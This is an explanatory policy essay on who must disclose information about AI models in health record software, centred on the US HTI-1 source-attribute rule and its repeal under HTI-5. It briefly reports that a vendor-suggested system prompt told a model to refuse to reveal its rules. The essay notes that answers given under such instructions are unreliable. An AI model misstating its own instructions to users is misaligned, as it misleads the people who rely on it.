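# Disclosure duties when AI models reach users through another vendor's platform

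## Who stands between an AI model and the people who use it?

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) that they never chose directly. A hospital buys software for keeping patient records, or an employer buys software for handling job applications, and the product contains a model, which is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The vendor may have trained the model itself, licensed it, or set up the software to send each request to another company's servers. The people relying on the output often cannot tell which. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, note that a model can power an application without users knowing it is there.

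A disclosure duty is a legal or contractual obligation to give another party specified facts about a model, such as what data went into it or how often it errs on elderly patients. Whoever writes such a duty has to decide which company owes the information and to whom. The US rule on health record software and the European Union's AI Act differ on this.

### A hospital with four tools

Hospitals supply unusually clear figures on where AI comes from. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US health department brief, put the share of American acute care hospitals with predictive AI in their record software at 71% in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Among the hospitals with such tools, 80% had some from the maker of their record software, 52% had some from other companies, and 50% had built some themselves.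 At least 32% must therefore run the record vendor's tools and another company's side by side. (About half of the hospitals approached answered the survey, and it did not cover tools that generate text.)

Imagine, then, one hospital whose record software offers four tools:

- (a) A sepsis score, which estimates a patient's risk of a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company that makes the record software built the model.
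- (b) A readmission score, which estimates the chance that a discharged patient will soon be back. Another company developed it, and the record software company licenses it and sells it as part of its product.
- (c) A separately bought tool. The hospital chose it, bought it from a different company and connected it to the record software itself.
- (d) A note summariser, which condenses a long patient record into a paragraph. The record software company built it on another company's large language model, a model trained on very large amounts of text and able to do many language tasks.

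A clinician may meet all four on the same screen, with nothing to show that their origins differ.

### What each party sees and controls

According to *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), AI systems often depend on a network of actors, each responsible for a different part of the work. The model developer trains the model. The platform vendor sells the product that contains it, in this case the record software. The deployer is the organisation that puts the tool into use, here the hospital. The user is the clinician, and the affected person is the patient.

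| Role | Controls | Can usually observe |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data; weights (the numbers that training sets); the model's basic instructions; the timing of updates | Results of its own tests on the model |
| Platform vendor | Choice of model; added instructions and filters; which parts of the record reach the model; how the output appears | Behaviour of the product in the vendor's own tests |
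| Deployer | Whether to switch the tool on; local settings such as alert thresholds; which wards and patients it covers | Results among its own patients |
| User | Whether to act on an output | One output at a time, next to the patient |
| Affected person | Very little | The decision, and sometimes the fact that a model played a part |

Real chains are messier than this. For the sepsis score, one company fills the first two roles, and a hospital that builds its own model is both developer and deployer. Other products involve more parties. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, describe an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains a language model, a second adapts it into the app, and two unrelated hospitals supply the data for the adaptation. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point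 out that a separate firm may host the model. Some people also reach a model directly from its developer, as *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) explains.

The instructions in the table show the widest gap between who controls the model and who can see how it is controlled. A system prompt is a standing text that the model receives before anything the user types, and it takes precedence over the user's requests. For the note summariser, the model developer may write one layer ("be helpful, refuse these topics") and the platform vendor another ("summarise for a hospital doctor, leave out billing codes"). Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position is Power* that companies add these layers without seeing each other's, and that end users see none of them. Users cannot rely on the model to tell them its instructions. A system prompt that Microsoft suggested to business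 customers told the model to decline to reveal its rules, and any answer a model gives under such instructions is unreliable.

The word "provider" causes confusion throughout this subject because EU law and American health care use it differently. In EU law, a provider is roughly the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, while in American health care it is a doctor or a hospital. A hospital that only uses the note summariser therefore calls itself a provider, but EU law calls it a deployer. The meaning of "deployer" also varies. Neumann and Zafar's group use it for companies that build applications on a model, which would include the platform vendor.

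### How information goes missing

A hospital cannot learn from its vendor what the vendor does not know. Hopkins and colleagues treat the chain as a graph and assume that each company knows its immediate suppliers, perhaps their suppliers, and little beyond. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call this limit the "accountability horizon". If the company that made the readmission score never gave the vendor error rates by age group, the hospital cannot get them from the vendor, even if it insists.

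Sometimes no company upstream has the information that users lack. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may not reach the organisation using a system. A company in the chain may withhold what it knows, probably for commercial confidentiality. It may not know that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several companies' components interact, and so appear only in use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) similarly argues that the developer of a model used in an autonomous system cannot fully anticipate what will go wrong in a particular configuration that someone else assembles later. A duty to disclose known risks therefore does not cover those that nobody has discovered.

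Testing practice widens the gap. Neumann and Singh argue that most evaluations either examine the model alone or test the finished application without looking inside it, which can show that something went wrong but not which component caused it. *Position is Power* gives some idea of how much the layers in between can matter. It tested six commercial language models with 50 demographic descriptions, placing information about a group either in the system prompt or in the user's message. In all six models, placing it in the system prompt produced more bias in the models' descriptions of those groups. It could also shift their rankings further when they decided who should get a scarce resource. The models are now old, and the size of the effect may have changed. Still, a test of the model alone would have missed the effect, and a hospital that cannot see the vendor's prompt cannot check for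 it.

A company may also have information but decline to share it, usually citing trade secrecy. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), a study done with a banking group, found that companies building on someone else's closed model struggle to get the technical detail they need, both because of confidentiality and because the model developer holds most of the expertise and bargaining power. These companies then have less information to give the deployer, who in turn has less to give the job applicant.

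Courts have tended to respect such secrecy even when a good deal is at stake. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examined all 24 proceedings in which someone sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, and found that courts declined to order disclosure in 21. The paper also shows that a description of software can look honest and still omit an important detail. An audit of the code of a similar program, FST, found that it ignored weakly informative parts of the DNA, which the documentation had not made apparent and which later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. These are criminal cases about specialised software, so they are weak evidence of how often a hospital would be refused disclosure.

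The other common reason for withholding information is security, since a precise account of a weakness helps an attacker. Bommasani and colleagues answer both objections by separating what can be public, such as general facts about risks, from specific vulnerabilities, which go first to the parties able to fix them. They add that a developer loses little by publishing what its competitors already know. Sharing information with a single customer under a confidentiality agreement is probably easier than publishing it in the case of the note summariser. This is less clear for the readmission score, because a record software company that builds its own sepsis score is a potential rival of the firm whose readmission score it resells.

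Information can also decay as it travels. Hopkins and colleagues studied chains in which each company's model feeds the next, and each company explains its own model by a linear approximation, meaning a list of how far the output moves when each input moves a little. The last company cannot freely probe the models upstream, so it combines their owners' explanations with its own. Write E_d for the expected squared error of the explanation at the top of a chain of d models, and E_1 for the error at the bottom. Under some simplifying assumptions they proved that

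E_1 ≤ C^(d−1) · E_d + K · (1 + C + … + C^(d−2)),

where the constants C and K depend on the size of the explanations and the noise in each estimate. If C is greater than 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, the combined explanations drifted further from those computed with full access as the chains got longer and wider. A person who followed a combined explanation would also have had to change more about themselves to get a different result. A written document forwarded unaltered does not decay like this, but one that each company condenses and rewrites for its own customers might well.

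Even accurate information about a model can go out of date, because the developer can update or withdraw the model. Hopkins and colleagues note that an upstream change may break a downstream product or make it behave unexpectedly. Cen and colleagues add that after an update or withdrawal, it may be impossible to examine the version that produced a disputed output.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers and found that they often did not think they had the power or responsibility to answer questions about possible harms. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) connects this attitude with building from ready-made parts, which encourages each company to answer only for the part it directly controls.

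### Four places to put the duty

A duty to disclose can fall on whoever made the model, whoever supplies it, whoever uses it, or whichever party a contract names.

One case for placing the disclosure duty on the model's maker is that it knows about the training data and tests, and can write one account for every product that contains the model. The drawback is that the maker may know little about where the model is used. The developer of a language model in a hospital's note summariser may not know that the hospital exists, let alone that most of its patients are over eighty.

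The platform vendor deals with both the model developer and the hospital, and only it has assembled the finished product, so the hospital would have a single place to ask. But a vendor can pass on only what it has received or found out for itself, and a small vendor has little leverage over a large model developer.

If the duty rests on the user, in practice the deploying organisation, the hospital must inform itself and then its clinicians and patients. It knows its own wards better than any outside company does, and Chang and colleagues found that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had checked at least some of their models for accuracy. But larger hospitals and those belonging to a system were more likely to run these checks, and a hospital cannot report on a system prompt it has never seen. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that software companies in the United States have at times shifted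 risk management onto end users, which works badly when those users lack practical control.

A buyer can use a contract to require exactly what it needs, including things a general rule would be unlikely to list, such as two weeks' notice before a model changes. Punzi and colleagues see contracts as a way to fill gaps that other duties leave. But the terms depend on bargaining power and bind only those who sign. The hospital has no agreement with the language model's developer, so it depends on whatever the vendor could negotiate.

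The choice of who must disclose matters more for some of the four tools than for others. A duty on the user falls on the hospital for all four, but the other options place the duty on different parties depending on the tool.

| Tool | Duty on the maker | Duty on the supplier | Duty by contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis score | Record software company | Record software company | Hospital and record software company |
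| Readmission score | The company that developed it | Record software company | Two contracts: hospital with record software company, and that company with the developer |
| Separately bought tool | Its developer | Whoever sold it to the hospital; the record software company only if allowing a connection counts as supplying | Hospital and seller |
| Note summariser | Model developer for the language model, record software company for what it built on top | Record software company | Two contracts: hospital with record software company, and that company with the model developer |

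A legislator can pick more than one column. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues for dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. For the note summariser, the model developer would describe the model, the record software company its instructions and filters, and the hospital its patients and local settings. This division seems sensible, but it leaves out errors that arise only when the three are combined. Those errors will go unreported unless somebody also has the job of testing the finished tool where it is used.

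## What did the US health IT rule make software vendors disclose, and for whose models?

A US federal rule published in January 2024 required companies selling certified hospital record software to give hospitals 31 items of information about every predictive tool they supplied, even if another company had made the tool. The US health department has repealed this requirement, effective 28 December 2026. The rule is still a useful case because its drafters had to decide in detail what a vendor must tell its customers and which models it is responsible for.

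### Why record software companies had to comply

The rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the health department that runs a certification programme for health software. Private bodies authorised by ONC certify products that meet its criteria. Software companies apply voluntarily, but Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays less to hospitals that do not use certified record software, so uncertified products are hard to sell to hospitals.

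ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), usually called HTI-1, revised many of the criteria. The relevant one, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), covers "decision support interventions", which are software features that help people make decisions. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions*, a guide for software companies, a product had to meet this criterion by the end of 2024 to keep counting as a basic electronic health record system. A vendor that offered no predictive tools could still pass, mainly by building the fields and controls that would let a hospital describe its own tools.

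Before HTI-1, certified software had for more than a decade shown users where guideline-based alerts came from, for example by citing the research behind them and naming who paid for the work. For tools that follow fixed rules, HTI-1 kept the four existing required disclosures and added nine on whether a tool uses data such as a patient's race or date of birth. It also created a much longer list for tools that learn from data.

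ONC can set conditions for companies that want a certificate, but under this programme it has no authority over a language model company that does not seek one, or over a hospital as a user of software. The duty therefore had to fall on the platform vendor, which ONC calls the "health IT developer" whether or not it developed the model. This left open how many of the tools on a hospital's screens the vendor should be responsible for.

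### Which tools counted as predictive

HTI-1 defines a predictive decision support intervention, or predictive DSI, as technology that supports decision-making, relies on an algorithm or model that derived relationships from training data, and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis.

The condition about training data excludes the most software. ONC explains that a sepsis model trained on large sets of patient data would probably qualify. The SOFA index, which hospitals use to rate how badly a patient's organs are failing, probably would not, because experts agreed on its rules. Software that forwards patients' messages to the right staff member would probably qualify if it learned from who had answered similar messages, but not if it followed fixed rules about message types. Body mass index does not qualify because it is simple arithmetic.

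The rule generally covers large language models. ONC excluded models that only look for patterns in unlabelled data, because their accuracy and fairness are hard or impossible to judge without a correct answer. A language model learns largely by predicting the next word of a text, and the text supplies the correct answer. ONC concluded that people can readily assess the validity and fairness of such predictions, but acknowledged that tests for a particular use might also help. This is a reasonable legal distinction, but those tests matter more than ONC's wording suggests, because accuracy at predicting the next word is weak evidence that a model will include an allergy when it summarizes a patient's record.

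ONC includes models that draft clinical notes among its examples because they support decisions about what to document. It doesn't list note summarisers, but they probably qualify too, since clinicians read summaries to decide what to do next and "analysis" is a broad word.

The definition applies to tools at every level of risk. Many commenters on the draft wanted to confine it to high-risk tools, or at least to clinical ones, leaving out scheduling and billing. ONC refused, arguing that sorting tools by risk is complicated and that a seemingly minor tool can affect a great many people. A model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments is an example, and researchers had already documented harm from scheduling models. ONC also did not exempt software that the Food and Drug Administration had authorised as a medical device. Vendors therefore had to disclose the same 31 items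 for a tool that suggests billing codes as for one that predicts sepsis.

How broadly the rule applied depended on vendors' judgement, because ONC made them responsible for deciding whether a tool met the definition and said it would not assess specific products. A vendor could conclude that its note summariser only saved reading time and did not support decisions, and a hospital might never learn of that choice.

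### The 31 source attributes

ONC calls each required item a "source attribute". It drew up the list after reviewing 17 sets of reporting recommendations from industry and academia. It favoured items that appeared often, that users could interpret, that helped identify bias, or that showed whether a model would work outside the setting where developers built it.

The attributes fall into nine groups. The sample entries below, for the hospital's sepsis score, are invented.

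| Group | Attributes | Sample entry for the sepsis score | Which ones could the vendor mark as unavailable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | A prediction: the chance of sepsis in the next six hours, from 0 to 100 | None |
| Purpose | 4 | For nurses and doctors treating adults on general wards; informs their judgement | None |
| Cautioned uses | 2 | Do not use for children; less reliable soon after surgery | None |
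| Development and inputs | 4 | Trained on adult admissions at 12 hospitals; uses age and sex but not race | None |
| Fairness process | 2 | The company compared missed cases across groups and rebalanced the training data | None |
| External validation | 4 | A university tested the score at two hospitals that had supplied no training data | All 4 |
| Measures of performance | 5 | Found 80% of cases in test data from the original 12 hospitals | 3: validity in outside data, fairness in outside data, studies of patient outcomes |
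| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | The company checks accuracy every three months; the latest results from this hospital | 2: validity and fairness in local data |
| Updates | 2 | The company retrains the model every two years | Both |

So the vendor could mark 11 of the 31 attributes as unavailable, and had to complete the other 20. The software had to show users when any of the 11 was missing, and the vendor had to add the information if it later came into existence. ONC allowed one more exception, for vendors that supply models taken from the medical literature, such as LACE+, a published formula for predicting readmission. These vendors may have no access to the original training data, so they could state that three more attributes were unavailable and impossible to reproduce: the demographic make-up of the training data, and the validity and fairness results on test data from the same source.

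One commenter worried that letting vendors leave gaps would reward them for not collecting data that might reveal bias. ONC replied that only the listed attributes could be missing. That limits the problem, but the optional attributes include some of the most useful ones. A model usually does best on data resembling its training data, so a hospital with different patients would learn more from an outside test, and more still from a study showing whether the tool reduced deaths. A vendor that had neither could still comply.

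ONC also chose no particular measure of performance and set no minimum score. Its stated aim was to help users judge whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe, and it left medical societies and industry to work out which measures suit which uses. This gave vendors considerable freedom in choosing which figures to report. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a tool raises an alarm for 16 of them and for 180 other patients. The vendor could report that the tool finds 80% of cases and correctly raises no alarm for about 82% of patients without sepsis, or that only about 8% of its alarms are right. Any of these figures could serve as a measure of validity, but a ward that expects most alarms to be genuine needs the last one.

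The descriptions had to be in plain language and could be fairly general. Software companies, insurers and trade associations objected that the list would expose trade secrets, and some wanted the right to redact. ONC replied that medical journals already require much of the same information from researchers who publish models, and that the public benefit outweighed any remaining concern. But it also made concessions. Vendors did not have to reveal a model's parameters or the details of how they defined its inputs. They had to say whether a model used particular kinds of data, but only nine: race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances such as food insecurity, and health assessments such as disability status. (Following an executive order, ONC later stopped requiring certified software to support the data on sexual orientation and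 gender identity.)

Limiting the inputs in this way protects secrets but keeps some useful information from users. For example, a vendor would not have had to disclose that its sepsis score used whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. A clinician would want to know that, because a high score might then largely reflect a colleague's suspicion of sepsis.

### Whose tools the vendor had to answer for

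ONC's 2023 proposal would have required each vendor to declare whether its product "enables or interfaces with" predictive tools. A product would enable a tool if the tool's calculation ran inside the product, no matter who wrote the tool. It would interface with a tool that ran elsewhere if it launched that tool or delivered the results to users. A vendor that answered yes would have taken on the duties about source attributes and risk management. For tools made by others, the product would also have had to show conspicuously which attributes were missing.

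Vendors objected that they could not know when they were under this duty. Certified software has a standard interface for outside applications, and a hospital can use it to add a tool from a company that has no contract with the vendor. A vendor might truthfully answer no when it applied for its certificate, but the answer would become wrong if even one customer connected a predictive tool months later. ONC accepted that cautious vendors would all have answered yes, which would have defeated the purpose of asking.

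Some commenters also worried about competition, because a start-up might have to give a description of its model to a much larger health record software company, which could misuse the information or refuse to display it. Others expected the large vendors to describe their own tools fully but make little effort to collect and display information about other companies' tools.

In the final rule, ONC dropped the declaration and adopted a narrower test than "enables or interfaces with". Vendors had to provide source attributes only for tools "supplied by the health IT developer as part of its Health IT Module". A module is a certified product or part of one. ONC interpreted "supplied by" to mean that the vendor "has taken on stewardship and accountability" for the tool, and "as part of its Health IT Module" to mean that the vendor had explicitly offered or provided its customers the technical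 capability to use it.

Under this test, a vendor counted as supplying a tool whether it built the tool itself, included a published model such as LACE+ in what it offered customers, or incorporated another company's large language model. A tool from a vendor's subsidiary counted as the vendor's own.

The disclosure duty did not cover tools that the customer chose to add, even if they drew data from the vendor's software and showed their output there while a clinician was working. ONC gave the example of a laboratory that uses a predictive model to produce a test result. The result appears in the patient's record, but the record software company does not have to explain the model because it did not supply it. Tools that a hospital had built for itself were excluded for the same reason.

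An application that a hospital picked from a vendor's app store probably did not count as "supplied" by the vendor, even though the vendor helped the hospital find it. ONC also tied the duty to products certified under this criterion, which suggests that a vendor could avoid it by selling a predictive tool as a separate, uncertified product.

The advantage of the narrower test is that a vendor knows what it sells, so it can tell in advance what it must disclose and can refuse to sell a tool whose maker will not explain it. ONC thought that a vendor including another company's tool would usually have a contract and close technical contact with that company, and so would be well placed to get the information. The drawback is that the duty depends on the sales channel. A hospital was entitled to the attributes of a readmission score it obtained through its record software company, but HTI-1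 gave it no right to any of them if it bought the same score directly from the firm that made it.

Judging by the survey by Chang and colleagues, the rule covered some tools at most hospitals with predictive AI, since most had tools from the maker of their record software. But about half had built some tools themselves, which the rule didn't cover, and about half had tools from other companies, which it covered only if the record vendor supplied them.

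ONC also dropped the plan to flag missing attributes for tools that the vendor did not supply. Supporters had argued that the flags would help clinicians judge how far to trust a tool and would push its maker to be more open. Opponents said that vendors would end up policing other firms, and that a message about unavailable information would be misleading and unfair to the tool's maker. Some suggested just labelling such tools as third-party products, but ONC chose not to require that either.

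It expected market pressure to lead to disclosure instead, and compared the situation to buying a used car. Buyers prefer a car that comes with a full history report, so sellers have a reason to provide one, and hospitals would similarly come to prefer tools with complete attributes. This is plausible for a hospital comparing two products before it signs a contract. It helps the clinician less, because the clinician did not choose the tool and may see its output next to that of a tool the vendor did supply, with nothing to show that only one of them has documented attributes.

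### The duties that came with the list

The vendor had to keep the attributes complete and up to date, and its software had to make them available to a "limited set of identified users". ONC had first proposed letting any user view them through a link or directly on the screen. Commenters replied that most of the information matters when a hospital is buying or installing a tool, and that too much of it on the screen would get in the way. The final rule let each hospital decide who had access, so it could put a link beside every score or give access only to the staff who choose software. Nobody had to read the attributes, and vendors did not have to publish them, though customers were free to discuss them in public.

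The software also had to let selected hospital users record and change the attributes of any predictive tool, and add new attributes. ONC reasoned that a tool's accuracy varies between hospitals, so the hospital using it often has the most relevant results. It also thought extra attributes would allow for newer kinds of tool, including language models. Vendors and device makers feared that customers would garble their descriptions or alter the stated purpose of an authorised medical device. ONC answered that vendors were not responsible for what customers wrote and could keep the original text available alongside the edits.

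The vendor also had to manage the risks of every predictive tool it supplied. It had to analyse possible harms under eight headings (validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy), take steps to reduce the risks it found, and have policies on matters such as how it acquired and used data. ONC adapted the headings from a framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, but did not prescribe tests or an acceptable level of risk.

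Vendors had to publish a summary of these risk management practices at a web link that anyone could open without registering. People outside the hospital could therefore inspect the summary, but the vendor decided how detailed it should be. ONC had also proposed making vendors compile full documentation and provide it on request, but dropped this after they objected. The public summary was thus the main written evidence of risk management that the rule required.

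ONC had proposed a yearly review of the risk documentation, but the final rule set no fixed interval. From January 2025, vendors had to review the attributes, the risk practices and the public summary on an ongoing basis and update them "as necessary".

Checks on these disclosures were light. ONC explains that a vendor met the criterion by attesting to the certification body that its product conformed, and that the body verified that the vendor had done so. A certificate therefore showed that the vendor had promised to provide the attributes, but not that anyone outside the company had compared them with the model.

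### How the rule applied to the hospital's four tools

The sepsis score is the simplest of the four tools described earlier. The record software company built the model and supplies it, so it had to disclose all the attributes and had the training data and test results needed to write them. It might have needed the hospital's help to get results for the hospital's own patients, and it could mark those attributes as unavailable until somebody had measured the results.

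The readmission score also fell under the rule, although another company developed it. The record software vendor licenses the score and sells it as part of its product, which is what ONC meant by taking on stewardship. The vendor had to obtain from the developer the demographic make-up of the training data and the results of the developer's own tests. If the developer refused, the vendor could not mark these attributes as unavailable, because the exception for irrecoverable data was meant for models known only from published literature. On a plain reading of the rule, the vendor had to negotiate harder or stop supplying the score, which put indirect pressure on a developer that ONC could not regulate.

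The final rule did not require disclosure about the tool the hospital bought separately. That tool may well be a predictive DSI, and its output may appear on the same screen as the sepsis score, but the record software company did not supply it, and the company that did was outside the certification programme for this purpose. Under the proposal, the record software would have "interfaced with" the tool and would at least have had to show which attributes were missing. The final rule instead gave the hospital a set of fields that it could fill in with whatever information its contract had secured from the seller.

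The rule also covered the note summariser if the record software vendor classed it as a predictive DSI, because the vendor built it and offers it to customers. ONC's list of attributes was difficult to apply here because it suits a model that a company trains on patient records for one purpose. The summariser depends on a language model that another company trained on vast amounts of general text, and much of what the vendor had to disclose concerns that training.

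| Attribute | Who could provide it for the note summariser? | Could the vendor mark it as unavailable? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use, patients and users | Record software company | No |
| Criteria for including or excluding training data | Model developer | No |
| Demographic make-up of the training data | Model developer, if anyone | No |
| Validity and fairness in test data from the same source as the training data | Model developer | No |
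| Validity and fairness in other data | Record software company, by testing summaries of real records | Yes |
| Validity and fairness at the hospital | Hospital and record software company together | Yes |
| How, and how often, the tool changes | Model developer for the language model; record software company for its own instructions | Yes |

The exceptions fit this tool poorly. The vendor could test summaries against real patient records and report how often they contained errors, which is probably what the hospital most wants to know, but the rule let it mark those results as unavailable if it had never run the tests. The vendor did have to complete the entries on training data, which it could hardly do without the model developer's help. Even the developer may not know what share of its training text came from or described people of a given age or race, because most text has no such labels.

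It is also hard to answer whether the summariser uses a patient's race as an input. The vendor can say that it does not send the model the race field from the patient's record, but the model still reads the patient's race if a doctor's note mentions it, so a plain "no" for that attribute would mislead.

ONC considered language models and rejected the view that they are complete black boxes about which nobody can say anything useful. It described the 31 attributes as a minimum to which vendors could add. But it also confirmed that HTI-1 did not compel other parties to give vendors information. A vendor that wanted to complete the entries on training data had to persuade the language model's developer to help, choose a more open model, or write something general from the developer's public documents. The developer might not have agreed, given the trouble that Punzi and colleagues found in recruitment.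 A very large record software company might have persuaded a developer, but a small one could probably have offered only a sentence or two about "publicly available text".

The list also has no attribute for the name or version of an underlying model. It requires the name of the "intervention developer", but the summariser's vendor could reasonably have entered its own name. A hospital could then have received a list with every attribute filled in without learning whose language model was processing its patients' records, or whether that model had changed since the vendor last tested the tool.

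## Why did the United States repeal that rule?

ONC repealed the source attributes mainly because it had no public evidence that anyone used them, nearly a year after vendors had to start providing them. It also wanted to reduce vendors' costs, and the Trump administration had told agencies to undo rules that might hold back AI. Most commenters on this part of the plan opposed it, and some argued that ONC had misjudged who the readers were.

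### From proposal to final rule

The repeal is one part of HTI-5, a broader rule that cuts back the certification programme for health software. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to reduce what companies spend on complying with federal regulations. In another order that month, he told them to review measures they had taken under President Biden's 2023 order on AI and to undo those that conflicted with the aim of American dominance in AI. ONC had cited Biden's order when it adopted the source attributes, and in its proposal for HTI-5 it said that removing them would comply with the new order. It also noted that it had first proposed the attributes more than six months before Biden signed his order, so the order was not their origin, though the two had similar aims.

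ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revising 7. It released the proposal on 22 December 2025 and published it a week later. ONC received 305 comments, and the comment period closed on 27 February 2026. By August the White House budget office was reviewing the final text, according to WEDI, an industry group for electronic health data exchange.

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026 and published it on 28 October. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), the rule removes 14 criteria, revises 7 and leaves 39 unchanged. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ONC also postponed its planned changes to the rules on information blocking, which stop companies and hospitals from obstructing the exchange of health data. ONC therefore gave up a large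 part of its original plan but kept the repeal of the source attributes.

Three of the rule's amendments take effect on 1 January 2027 and the rest on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a procedural review by the congressional audit agency. The repeal of the source attributes takes effect on the December date, so vendors formally have to provide them until then.

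### What ends and what stays

Both sides in the debate over HTI-5 usually call the source attributes "model cards", a general name for short structured documents about a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. The final rule ends the duty to provide the source attributes and the duties that came with it, but keeps the rest of the decision support criterion.

| Duty of the record software vendor | From 28 December 2026 |
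|---|---|
| Provide 31 source attributes for each predictive tool it supplies | Ends |
| Let selected hospital users view, record, change and add attributes | Ends |
| Analyse and reduce the risks of the predictive tools it supplies, and publish a summary of how it does so | Ends |
| Keep the attributes and risk practices under ongoing review | Ends |
| Let selected hospital users activate decision support tools, both fixed-rule and predictive | Stays |

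The change probably affects tools that follow fixed rules as well as predictive tools. ONC proposed to delete all source-attribute requirements, and Pennic lists the same paragraphs of the regulation among those the final rule removes. Those paragraphs also contain the 13 items for fixed-rule tools, four of which predate HTI-1.

ONC also proposed to narrow the patient data that certified software must support for predictive tools. HTI-1 had required support for every item in a standard set of health data, even whether a patient's phone number was a home or mobile number. Vendors told ONC that this was expensive and of doubtful value, and ONC agreed that predictive models were unlikely to use phone numbers. The complaint seems fair, but ONC could have fixed it without changing the disclosure requirements.

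After the repeal, the certification programme will not require disclosure about any of the hospital's four tools. The record software vendor may well keep the card it has already written for its own sepsis score. The hospital could lose more information about the readmission score, because the vendor will no longer have a legal reason under HTI-1 to press that score's developer for test results. Nothing changes for the tool the hospital bought separately, since HTI-1 never covered it.

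### Who was supposed to read the cards?

In the proposal, ONC wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed even one attribute. It also knew of no case in which the attributes had led a hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on its own patients. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume in HTI-1 that hospitals would value this information when deciding whether to use a tool.

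This is weak evidence that nobody read the attributes. ONC had never required anyone to count how often people opened them, and a hospital that turned down a tool after reading them had no reason to announce it. The duty had also been in force for less than a year. Still, a regulator that imposes costs should be able to show some benefit, and ONC could not. California's attorney general, who defended the cards at length, also did not name a hospital that had changed a decision because of one.

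The claim that clinicians had no use for the cards came from vendors. In April 2025 the EHR Association, a trade group for health record software companies, told ONC that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to engage with source attributes while treating patients. This is probably true, and even Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the repeal, accepts that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside.

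Some commenters replied that the main readers were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, not bedside clinicians, because those teams decide whether to buy a tool and later check whether it works as promised. So the rule hadn't necessarily failed if clinicians rarely opened the cards. This is probably the most serious objection to ONC's reasoning, and ONC had already accepted much of it in HTI-1 when it let hospitals limit access to the staff who choose software.

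The proposal's reference to an "administrator" covers people who sit on such committees, so ONC was also claiming to have no evidence that they used the cards. Nonalgorithmic reports that, in the final rule, ONC acknowledged the value of transparency, repeated that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, and removed the duty despite opposition from a large majority of commenters. Neither ONC's lack of evidence nor clinicians' rare use of the cards during care shows that committees did not use them.

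The California Department of Justice (2026) offered evidence that hospitals lack this kind of information. In August 2022 it began asking hospitals in the state how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in the decision tools they bought. Many said they generally knew little about how vendors built their models, often because vendors treated the details as proprietary, and relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but reported no check on whether this reduced bias.

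The letter also cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 responses rated transparency about AI as important. But the respondents were members of an organisation that promotes responsible AI, and people can rate transparency as important without ever opening a card. The hospital inquiry is better evidence. It supports the view that hospitals needed the information, but it began before the source attributes existed, so it does little to show whether HTI-1 gave hospitals that information in a usable form.

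One of California's examples suggests how a procurement team could have used a card. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a widely used algorithm for choosing patients for extra care underestimated the needs of Black patients. It used predicted health care costs as a measure of need, but Black patients often had less access to care, so less was spent on them. HTI-1 required vendors to state what a tool's output was. An entry reading "predicted health care costs" would have given a careful buyer a reason to ask whether cost was a fair measure of illness, although it would not have revealed the size of the bias.

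California argued that ONC should improve the cards if hospitals found them hard to use. It pointed to a Texas settlement with a health care AI company over false claims about its products, and warned that hospitals cannot make good use of inadequate or misleading cards. Both points support better checks as much as they support keeping the cards, because HTI-1 did not require anyone outside the vendor to compare a card with the model.

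Nonalgorithmic's main example, which also concerns checking, is Medicare's ongoing test of AI in decisions on whether to approve treatment in advance. In the first three months, officials sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after human review. The public learned this because officials kept records and a campaign group sued to obtain them. A model card written before the pilot could not have included these results, but a duty to monitor and update might have revealed similar ones.

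### What the $1.55 billion covers

ONC estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. Pennic explains that this is a net present value, meaning the worth today of all future savings. ONC expects $108.1 million a year from 2027, for ever, and discounts later savings at 7% a year. The total is then simply the yearly amount divided by the discount rate:

$108.1 million ÷ 0.07 ≈ $1.54 billion

The small difference from $1.55 billion is presumably due to rounding. If the savings are the same every year, about half of the total comes from the years after 2036.

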